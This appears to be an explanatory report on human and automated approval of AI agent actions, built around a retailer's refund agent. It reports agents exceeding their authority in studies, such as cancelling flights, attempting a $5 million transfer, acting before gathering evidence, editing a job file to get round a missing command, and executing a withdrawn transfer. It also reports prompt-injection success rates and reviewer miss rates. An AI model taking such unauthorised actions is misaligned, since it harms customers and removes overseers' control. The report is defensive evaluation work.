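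People seem to review plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of requests for single actions. This doesn't prove that people catch more harm in plans, since a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, and most single actions are probably fine. But the figures suggest that people are willing to disagree with an agent about what it should do, which they know more about than whether a particular command is safe.

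Plan approval works for the refund agent if the plan fixes the values that matter. The fixed list that the finance manager approves for a batch run does this, leaving the agent almost nothing to choose. A plan to "refund the customers affected by the recall" would still let the agent choose the customers and the amounts.

A person can also check an agent's work partway through, rather than only at the start or the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When something had gone wrong, participants usually read the history from the beginning to find the first bad step, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

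The researchers used this pattern to build a model for scheduling checks. Each step has its own chance of being right. If every step is 90% reliable, ten steps in a row all succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). For each possible checkpoint, the model adds the time a user needs to confirm the work and the time needed to find the first wrong step, correct it and redo what followed, with this second part weighted by the chance of an error. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

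In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Compared with one check at the end, checkpoints chosen by the model cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Time fell by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

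These savings are probably larger than a company with a reliable agent would see, because the researchers planted an error in six of each participant's seven trials. The study also did not compare the checkpoints with approval of every action. More importantly for refunds, Zhou and colleagues measured only time, and their checkpoints came after the agent had acted. A team leader who checks after the third step can't recover a payment made in the second. The researchers suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The retailer can require approval before any large payment and check the rest of a long task occasionally.

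### Whether the agent can decide when to ask

It would be simpler to have the agent act when it has what it needs and ask when it doesn't. The agent may also come across a problem while working that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Several tests from 2026 examine how well agents choose between acting and asking.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured information that the agent needed. For example, a database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Each task had three to five such gaps, for a total of 1,131. The agent had a tool to ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those that addressed one of the gaps.

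The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's questions that were relevant and the share of gaps that it resolved by asking, so it stays low if either share is low. An agent that asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant, and resolves four gaps out of five scores 14.5%.

When the four models had all the information, they solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, the success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it resolved 61% of the gaps in the information and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14% of the gaps.

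The test is deliberately severe. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and the researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking. In ordinary work, an agent can often guess right or make an error that doesn't matter, so the low pass rates exaggerate how often not asking would ruin a task. The share of gaps resolved is a more direct measure, but it was poor too. Better training may help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the field it had not been trained on.

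Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Most of the gaps became visible only after work had begun, so a person who approved the plan at the start would probably have missed them too.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a question about the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through a long task. Questions about inputs, such as which file to use, kept their value until about halfway. Asking any question after the midpoint gave worse results than never asking. Together, the two studies support settling the goal with a person before work starts and letting the agent ask about details soon after. But Gulati and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks. A question just before an irreversible payment may still be worth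 asking, because it can prevent a loss even if it delays the task.

Asking a person is useful only if the agent waits for the answer before acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records, which means that the agent should refuse or ask. A pair counts only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

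The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of cases where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. They were no more careful when an action would change something, holding back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that called for a change and 61.8% of tasks that called only for a report. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before flagging that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another, three models attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

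In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and describe a failure that the retailer could easily overlook. A customer asks for a refund because the shop charged her twice. The agent refunds the right charge in the right amount without checking that it was a duplicate. The result is correct only by luck, because the same agent would also have refunded a valid charge.

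The models did well when they only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action, getting up to 97.7% of decisions right. They did much worse when they had to gather the evidence and act. In tasks that called for one action, between 31% and 61% of runs met every requirement, depending on the model and the software around it. Agents made 37% to 67% of their attempts to act before they had all the evidence they needed. Once they had it, they nearly always carried out the action correctly.

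The researchers then made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and gave those cases to three of the agents. The agents still acted in about half of the runs, and a warning in their instructions that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. As with the refund limits, the company would do better to require the evidence in software. The refund tool could check the payment records itself and reject any refund for a "duplicate" unless they show two matching charges.

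A separate program could also decide when the agent should consult a person. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a small model picks one of four moves at each decision point: ask the user, search for information, take a reversible action or commit to an irreversible one. To train it, the researchers copied simulated tasks at 1,036 points, tried each permitted move in a separate copy, and let the agent finish. They scored each result for success, then subtracted a penalty for interaction and another for any irreversible action taken without the required authority.

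Of 18 ways of choosing, "always commit" ranked last and "always ask" second last, both below a random choice. This supports asking selectively, but the ranking depends on the researchers' decision to penalise an unauthorised irreversible action the same as a failed task. For a retailer, one wrong batch run could do more harm than a hundred unfinished complaints, and if the penalty reflected that, "always ask" might rank much higher. The researchers' trained model slightly raised the benchmark's average overall score, by 0.02 to 0.06, but it also increased unauthorised irreversible actions in every evaluation for which they reported them. They describe the gain as an improvement in task competence, not safety.

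All of these tests used simulated work, and models may improve at it quickly. For now, the results are a poor basis for letting an agent decide alone whether a payment needs approval. The retailer should encourage its agent to ask for help at any time, since some of its questions will reveal gaps in the rules. But the agent's confidence shouldn't override an approval the owner requires. Even if the agent is certain that a $900 refund is correct, the refund should wait for the team leader.

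## Building the approval pause into the software

A rule that a $900 refund must wait for a team leader's approval has no effect until the software enforces it. While the agent waits, a server may restart, the team leader may go home, or a colleague may deal with the same customer. The software has to preserve the request through all of this, apply the team leader's answer only to that refund, and issue the refund once or not at all.

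### From the held call to the payment

The pause begins when the model outputs the refund call. The runtime holds the call before it reaches the payment company and saves the state of the task, including the conversation, the results so far and the call itself. It then sends the exact request to someone with the authority to approve it, and waits. When the person answers, the runtime records the answer. If the person approves the refund, the runtime checks that the facts behind the approval still hold, makes the payment once and returns the result to the model, which continues the case.

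This pseudocode is an invented example for the retailer:

```
when the agent calls refund(order, amount):
    request = save(task, order, amount, evidence, deadline)
    send request to the team leaders on shift
    pause the task

when a person answers a request:
    ignore the answer if the request is closed
        or the person may not approve it
    record who answered, what, when and why
    if refused:  close the request; resume the task with the reason
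    if approved: set "approved" and an expiry time; pay(request)

pay(request):
    lock the order
    if request is "approved":
        if the approval has expired
            or refunded + reserved + amount > price of the order:
            set "cancelled"
        else:
            reserve the amount on the order; set "paying"
    unlock the order
    if request is "paying":
        send the refund to the payment company, key = request ID
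        record the result; set "paid"
    resume the task with the outcome
```

The idempotency key in the third block prevents a second payment if the reply to the first request is lost. If the server fails just after it sends the refund, the retailer can't tell whether the customer has her money. The request still has the status "paying", so the runtime sends the refund again with the same key. The key identifies the refund, so the payment company can recognise the repeat and return the first result. This works only if the payment company supports such keys.

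More simply, the agent can ask permission in the conversation and write the tool call after the person agrees, but the model may then lose track of what it is allowed to do. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 simulated retail cases each, once with an approval and once with a refusal. No model carried out a refused action, but seven of the 300 approved runs ended with work undone. In one, the agent made an approved cancellation, then asked again about a second change that had already been approved. Some of the seven were easier to defend, such as a run in which the agent found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm it. If the runtime keeps the original call, the model doesn't have to write it again.

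### What an approval covers

"Approved by Maria" is not enough for the software to act on. The record has to fix what Maria approved, so that the software can compare it with the payment it is about to make. For a $1,200 refund, the record might look like this:

| Fixed at approval | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Refund tool | Use of the approval for some other action |
| Values | Order 48213, $1,200, card ending 4471 | A refund of another amount, or to another customer |
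| Evidence | The complaint, the order and its refund history, as shown at 9:58 | A later dispute about what the approver saw |
| Approver | Maria, team leader, under her own login | An approval by somebody without the authority |
| Expiry | 11:00 the same day | Payment long after the facts have changed |
| Uses | One | A second payment on the same approval |

The approval request should show the values the tool will use. The refund tool looks up the card itself, so the runtime should do that lookup before it asks for approval and show Maria the last digits of the card it found. Otherwise, she would approve a payment without knowing where it would go.

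How long an approval should last depends on how fast the facts change. An hour may be reasonable for a refund, but too long for a purchase at a price that moves every minute. A short expiry time reduces the chance that something changes before the payment, but doesn't eliminate it.

### A refund approved at 10:00

Suppose a customer returns a $1,200 coffee machine. Maria approves the refund at 10:00, but the agent's server is restarting, so the task doesn't continue. At 10:20 the customer phones, and another employee, who can't see the pending request, refunds the order by hand. When the agent resumes at 10:30, it could refund the order a second time.

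Most of the checks pass. The tool, order, amount and card match the record. Maria had the authority to approve the refund, her approval is valid until 11:00, and nobody has used it. The idempotency key wouldn't prevent a second refund, because the employee's refund had a different key and the payment company would treat the agent's refund as new.

The check on the order's balance prevents the second payment. The refund tool reads the order again, finds that the customer has already received the full $1,200 back, and cancels the request. The agent learns that a colleague refunded the order at 10:20 and can close the case. The $2,000 limit in the retailer's authority record would also have stopped this payment, because two refunds of $1,200 come to $2,400. But it would have allowed two refunds of $900 on a $900 order.

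Current software doesn't necessarily make this check. Deng and colleagues tested a similar case in Agno, a framework for building agents, using a simulated bank. A person approved a transfer on condition that a set reserve stayed in the account, then another authorised payment reduced the balance before the agent continued. The agent made the transfer in all four runs with each of three models, even though doing so broke the condition. This shows that a framework can keep an approval but lose its condition, although twelve simulated runs don't show how often this happens in companies.

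The tool also has to check the balance and reserve the money in one locked step. Otherwise the employee could issue her refund between the agent's check and its payment. The lock works only if staff refunds go through the same order system. If employees can also issue refunds on the payment company's website, the tool should get the balance from the payment company. The retailer could avoid most such conflicts by showing employees the pending refunds.

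### How current frameworks pause and resume

Most companies will build the pause with a framework rather than from scratch. Four widely known frameworks are described in LangChain's pages on LangGraph, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* and Google's guide to its Agent Development Kit (ADK).

| Framework | How it pauses | How it resumes | Several requests at once |
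|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Saves its state at a point the developer chooses and waits indefinitely | The software sends the answer with the ID of the saved task | Pairs each answer with a request ID |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Stops at the end of the model's turn and returns the calls that need approval | The software loads the saved run, adds the decisions and runs it again | People can decide some now and others later |
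| Microsoft Agent Framework | Ends the run with an approval request in place of a final answer | The software passes the answer to a new run | The software repeats the process until no requests remain |
| Google ADK | Pauses the tool until a confirmation arrives | The software sends a reply with the ID of the request | Each reply names its own request |

Agent frameworks differ most in what happens to work done before the pause. When LangGraph resumes, it reruns the whole step from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If the step emails a customer before the pause, the customer will get the email twice. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate step. Even then, if a step fails after it has acted but before it finishes, a retry can repeat the action. ADK has a similar problem when a stopped workflow resumes. Google guarantees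 that each tool runs at least once, but not that it runs only once, so it advises developers in ADK's documentation to add a check for duplicates to tools that make purchases.

OpenAI's SDK resumes a run from the point where it was interrupted, but two servers could still load the same saved run by mistake. Microsoft's tutorial does not cover repeated execution or expired approvals. The retailer should therefore put the check for a second payment in the refund tool, whichever framework it chooses. It also needs to handle facts that change during the wait. LangChain advises reading prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, but developers have to write that step themselves.

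Developers also have to check who is answering the approval request. In one of Google's ADK samples, the tool reports that a manager approved a large reimbursement, but the code checks only that a confirmation arrived. A company that copies the sample needs to add a check that the person who confirmed is a manager.

Developers can also set the scope of an approval. According to OpenAI, an approval in its SDK normally applies to a single call, but the developer can extend it to every later call to the same tool in that run. If the retailer did this for refunds, Maria's approval of a $300 refund would also cover a $2,000 refund later in the run.

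When several requests are open, an approval can get lost. Deng and colleagues had agents propose two cancellations at once in ADK version 2.14.0. When both approvals came back in one combined reply, ADK carried out only one cancellation, in all three tasks and with all three models. It carried out both when the approvals came back separately. The researchers found no such loss in comparable runs of OpenAI's SDK and LangGraph.

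CrewAI, another framework, lost more approved actions. After certain pauses, it recorded the approval but never returned to the approved step, so 336 of 672 approved actions did not happen. The runs repeated 42 retail cases under different conditions, so a company should not expect the same 50% failure rate. With a repair to the code, CrewAI completed all 672 actions, and it blocked every refused action with or without the repair. These errors are safer than paying without approval, but they can leave a customer without her refund while the retailer's records show it as approved. A daily list of approvals without a matching payment would reveal these cases.

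Long waits are also a problem because the company may update the agent while a request is open. Google tells developers not to change a stopped workflow before resuming it, and OpenAI recommends keeping the old and new versions of its SDK installed side by side. For refunds, it is probably simpler to cancel open requests before an update and resubmit them afterwards.

### Working while a request is open

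An agent can work on other tasks while one is paused. In LangGraph, each task has its own saved state, so the retailer can leave one complaint waiting and start another. Letting the agent continue with the same complaint is riskier. It could safely look up the returns address while Maria decides, but it shouldn't tell the customer that her money is on its way, or change the order that Maria's decision is based on. The runtime can enforce this by allowing only lookups on an order while its approval request is open.

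Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a system that gives the agent more freedom while it waits for approval. The system manages work orders for businesses with several brands and shops, and 20 of its 85 tools require approval. When a call needs approval, the agent receives an ID for the pending request and can work on other tasks, tell the user about the delay or plan an alternative. The software notifies the agent when the decision arrives.

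While a call waits for approval, the software keeps a snapshot of it, including its values and the records it refers to, and runs that snapshot after approval. The agent therefore cannot change the values in the meantime, but the snapshot can become outdated. In the sequence that Pan and Hou describe, the general checks come before the approval, and the tool rereads the affected record only after it has acted. Unless the refund tool had its own balance check, this system would find the second $1,200 payment only after making it.

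The software's protection against repeated calls has a related weakness. It builds an idempotency key from some of the call's values and, for 24 hours by default, returns the first result for any later call with the same key. This stops an agent that retries too soon from creating the same work order twice. But if the retailer built its key from the order number and the amount, a customer owed two separate $300 refunds on one order would receive only the first, and the agent would proceed as if it had made both. A key taken from the approval request would distinguish the two refunds.

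In a test of 50 tasks, an agent using the same model completed 88% with Pan and Hou's tools and 64% with conventional ones. The two sets of tools also differed in how they searched for records, reported errors and suggested next steps, so the improvement can't be credited to the approval mechanism. During four weeks of use, the system unnecessarily raised the risk level of 23 out of 1,247 actions. Pan and Hou don't report how long people took to answer, how often they refused, or whether an approval ever went out of date.

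### Guarded Commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) deals with the separation of approval from the power to act, a problem that agents have made worse. A programmer who approved a change to her company's software used to add it to the main code under her own login. With an agent, she may approve the change on one screen while the agent holds the credential that puts it into effect, so the agent could go ahead without her approval.

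Their remedy is to take the credential away from the agent and give it to a small separate program, the commit adapter. The software writes each decision, with the evidence behind it, to a ledger that allows additions but no changes. Before it acts, the adapter compares the ledger with the proposed action and makes four checks, which would work as follows at the retailer:

- The task has passed through the right approval for the route it took. Maria's approval of a single refund doesn't cover a batch run, which needs the finance manager.
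- The decision was made under the version of the company's rules, and the state of the ledger, that the software fixed when the transaction began.
- The action is the one that the person approved. If Maria reduced the refund from $1,200 to $900, the ledger holds the original, the change and the result, and the adapter will pay only $900.
- If the software relied on an earlier decision or an automatic rule instead of asking Maria, that decision or rule is valid for this case, and the ledger contains a new record of its use.

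If any check fails, the adapter blocks the action. If the outside service doesn't respond, the adapter retries with an idempotency key derived from the approval record. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared their design with several current products and types of workflow software, including Claude Code, and found none that made all four checks without extra work.

These checks alone would not stop the second payment at 10:30, because they compare the action with the ledger, and the employee's refund changed the order but not the ledger. The design also applies the rules in force when the transaction began, while LangChain recommends rereading the policy after a long wait. Keeping to the original rules helps the retailer show later why it paid. But if it lowered its refund limit at 10:15, it would probably want the new limit to apply at 10:30, so it should record the original rules and also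 check the current ones.

The researchers have not tried the design in a working business. They tested the first check on 999 artificial workflow plans, and it accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan in which they had removed or misplaced an approval. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code changes, Wikipedia translations and writing suggestions. Wherever the original text survived, the rebuilt record matched it. This suggests that ordinary business data contain enough detail for such a ledger, but it doesn't show that the adapter would withstand errors in real use. None of the data included proof that the reviewers had the authority to decide.

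The same data are a reason to be careful about reusing approvals. Bindschaedler and colleagues counted how many reviews the software could have skipped because an identical situation had come up before. The share was 0.9% for code changes, 16.8% for translations and 72% for writing suggestions. But in about 38% of the writing reviews it would have skipped, the person decided differently from the time before. A rule that skipped short, supposedly low-risk translations differed from the human decision in about 63% of the reviews it removed. The person's second decision wasn't necessarily better, and taste in prose is less stable than a returns policy. Still, Maria may see a difference between two refunds that the software treats as identical, and a new review costs the retailer only about $2.

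### Silence, absence and refusal

The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. Otherwise, the framework's default applies, which in LangGraph is to wait forever. Cloudflare, which sells web infrastructure, offers some approvals that can stay open for months or years and others that expire at a time the developer sets. The retailer cancels unanswered requests after a day. If it treated silence as consent, refunds would go out unchecked whenever the team leaders were too busy to review them.

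Cancelling harms a customer with a good claim, who waits a day for nothing. In other work, waiting can do more damage than acting, so the company can let the agent take a smaller step that is easy to undo. An agent that suspects somebody has used a stolen card could hold the parcel in the warehouse without approval and leave a person to decide whether to cancel the order.

The software should set one time limit for answering a request and a separate one for how long the approval stays valid. A refund request can stay open until the next day, since a late answer is still useful. Once Maria has approved it, the payment should take seconds, so a gap of more than an hour suggests that something has gone wrong.

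If Maria is away, the software can send the request to the other team leaders on shift and close it when one of them answers. It should not pass the request down to someone with less authority just because they are available. If no team leader works at night, the agent can tell the customer to expect a decision in the morning.

A refusal should end the request and give the agent a reason. OpenAI's SDK lets the developer send the model a message with the refusal, and Pan and Hou's system returns the approver's explanation. The agent can then tell the customer, for example, that the order is outside the returns period. An agent that receives only notice of a failed call may try again. The runtime should attach the earlier refusal to any new request for the same order, so that a second team leader doesn't approve it without knowing that Maria said no.

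Maria may also change her mind after approving. In the Agno tests, a person withdrew an approved transfer in a written message and approved a different one. In all four such runs with each model, the agent made the withdrawn transfer before it processed the message. The retailer needs a cancel button that changes the approval record, because the agent may process a message in the conversation too late.

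Deng and colleagues also tested refusals in public workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting business software. In four of the 59 workflows they could compare, the protected action went ahead after the person chose "Reject". Three of the four never checked the person's answer, and the other followed its path for refusals but recorded the status as "Approved". The researchers had picked workflows whose approval steps were easy to interpret, so the share may differ in other workflows. An inspection that looked only for an approval step would have passed all four. Before launch, the retailer should refuse a test refund and then check the payment account to see whether the money has moved.

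## How well reviewers catch harmful actions

The software can hold a $900 refund until a team leader answers, but this protects the retailer only if she refuses the refunds that shouldn't go out. Most requests will be fine, and after forty good ones she may click "Approve" on the next without opening the order. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. The best measurements of it come from coding agents, which can ask for approval dozens of times in a session.

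### People and an automated reviewer on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared people with auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

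Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
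| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, human testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer (auto mode) missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even near the start about five in six testers approved a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Sending people fewer requests may help, but it won't make them careful reviewers. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked fastest, some of the decline reflects differences between testers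 rather than fatigue.

Anthropic makes the product and published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had little to lose, and an engineer whose own customer database was at risk would probably read more carefully than someone paid to work on a stranger's code. Because the researchers planted obviously dangerous commands, the experiment shows little about commands that look ordinary but do harm in a particular setting.

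Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the experiment. It had earlier published error rates for auto mode in real use, where the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of the actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

### What happens in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions, but most of those actions are probably harmless, so the high rate is weak evidence of fatigue. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to run programs and delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For many developers, then, the alternative to an automated reviewer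 is having no review.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose accounts had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% among auto mode sessions. It was also higher for manual sessions at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

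These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often an ordinary session ends in harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't tell how much of the difference could be chance. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes.

More importantly, users chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the reviewer as a research preview in March, and it became generally available only in July, so the people who used it in May and June were early adopters. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves also do their riskiest work in manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse even if both kinds of review were equally good. The comparison agrees with the experiment, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

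### Harm that depends on what the user meant

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch on actions that are harmful only in some circumstances. For example, cancelling a computing job is harmless if the job belongs to the user but harmful if it belongs to a colleague, whereas a command that wipes a disk is dangerous whoever asked for it.

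The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might cover, and how much was at stake. One request was to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" in a system that also held other people's jobs with similar names. For each request, fixed rules determined which items the agent was allowed to act on.

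The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were outside what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions, or 19.8%. A Claude model judged the actions against the rules, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

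Part of the miss rate arises because auto mode is designed not to review edits to files in the project folder, which programmers can normally inspect and reverse. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unauthorised. Among the remaining actions, auto mode still allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

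Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones, while Anthropic measured mistakes in everyday work. They also didn't test human reviewers, so nobody knows whether people would have done better. The user might have, because she knows which jobs are hers, but a colleague reading "cancel job-dev-4819-x" on a screen would have known no more than the automated reviewer.

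Anthropic has changed auto mode since April, so the 81% figure applies to an early version. But according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, the reviewer still doesn't check most edits in the working folder. This is reasonable for code, but a company that keeps price lists or job queues in the same folder should move them elsewhere or require approval for changes.

For the retailer, errors of this kind, such as refunding the wrong customer when two have similar names, are probably more common than obviously dangerous commands.

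### Giving an automated reviewer more to go on

Even a reviewer that knows what the user wants may not know what a command will do. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to clear out temporary files with `make clean`, but each project defines that command for itself, and it may also delete the source code. To address this problem, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, a reviewer that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

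In tests on two sets of tasks, harm was less common with Caper than with auto mode inside Claude Code. The first set had 682 ordinary development requests, each of which could lead to a specific harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of them with auto mode and in 10.0% with Caper. The second set had 102 tasks, each involving a tool that did more damage than its name suggested. Harm occurred in 62.7% of them with auto mode and in 6.9% with Caper.

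Every dangerous task in the second set had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command. The researchers' own reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it read only the conversation and the command, but 1.0% when it also read the report of effects. So the extra evidence reduced false alarms as well as harm, which stricter instructions alone would not have done.

Wu and colleagues designed Caper and also built the second set of tasks, to test the weakness that Caper addresses. They ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model, while Anthropic's customers normally get a Claude model, so the figures may not match what a customer would see. Caper is of little use for refunds, because nobody can restore the earlier state once a payment is sent. The refund tool could instead calculate the result without paying and report, for example, that a batch would pay $18,000 to 400 customers,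 12 of whom had already received a refund.

Clearer rules also help reviewers. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models as reviewers on 2,643 artificial tool calls covered by 28 rules. When he added examples of what each rule did and didn't forbid, all 23 models that he could compare caught more violations, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of them raised fewer false alarms. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while its false alarms fell from 30.6% of harmless actions to 4.8%. Beno works for Agent Approve and tested only artificial cases, but adding examples takes little work. The retailer could forbid its agent to promise compensation and explain that "we'll send you a $50 voucher" is a promise, while "a colleague will check whether we owe you anything" isn't.

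When employees tell an agent what it is allowed to do, reviewers have fewer bad actions to catch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested four agent products on harmless tasks. When the prompt no longer stated what the user had consented to, the rate at which agents went beyond the task rose by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

### The case for and against automated reviewers

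Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous actions. He worries most about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in text it reads, and wants more independent confirmation before he believes Anthropic's claims to have dealt with it. He would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

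In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But with permission checks off and no other safeguards, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all the protection in that test therefore came from the models themselves, and little came from auto mode's reviewer. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent made a clearer difference in the same test, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

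An automated reviewer can also increase the number of actions that need review. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. People who don't have to watch an agent can run several at once. In the experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so auto mode would let through as many as the testers did only if the number of dangerous commands rose nearly eightfold. An increase that large seems unlikely for routine coding, but a smaller one would be enough at a company whose reviewers are better than the testers.

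People and software also make different kinds of mistakes. A tired team leader may approve one bad refund, but an automated reviewer that misjudges a type of action will probably repeat the mistake for every customer. The vendor can also correct the software for every customer at once. After the AI safety company Apollo Research showed Anthropic attacks that auto mode had missed, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting. On a fresh set of attacks, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. The overall miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

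For routine coding commands, the evidence favours an automated reviewer over a person clicking through prompts. It doesn't justify removing people from decisions that depend on what a customer or colleague wants, or that could cause losses the company can't bear. The customers Vorwerck interviewed divide the work in much the same way. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro approves code reviews himself before colleagues receive them, and a manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic presumably chose satisfied customers for the article, but these exceptions to automated approval are sensible.

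Such exceptions, like the refund limits, belong in the software's settings. Auto mode follows an instruction such as "don't deploy until I've checked", but Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

### What the approval screen shows

A company that keeps a person in charge of a decision can still improve what she sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four approval screens. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

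The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about requests that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
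| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The values, the user's instructions and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen quoted the user's original instructions, listed the exact action, and explained in two sentences that the agent had built the attachment from full invoices and that sending it would give the auditor those invoices. It linked this explanation to the events it was based on and left the reviewer to decide whether the effect was acceptable.

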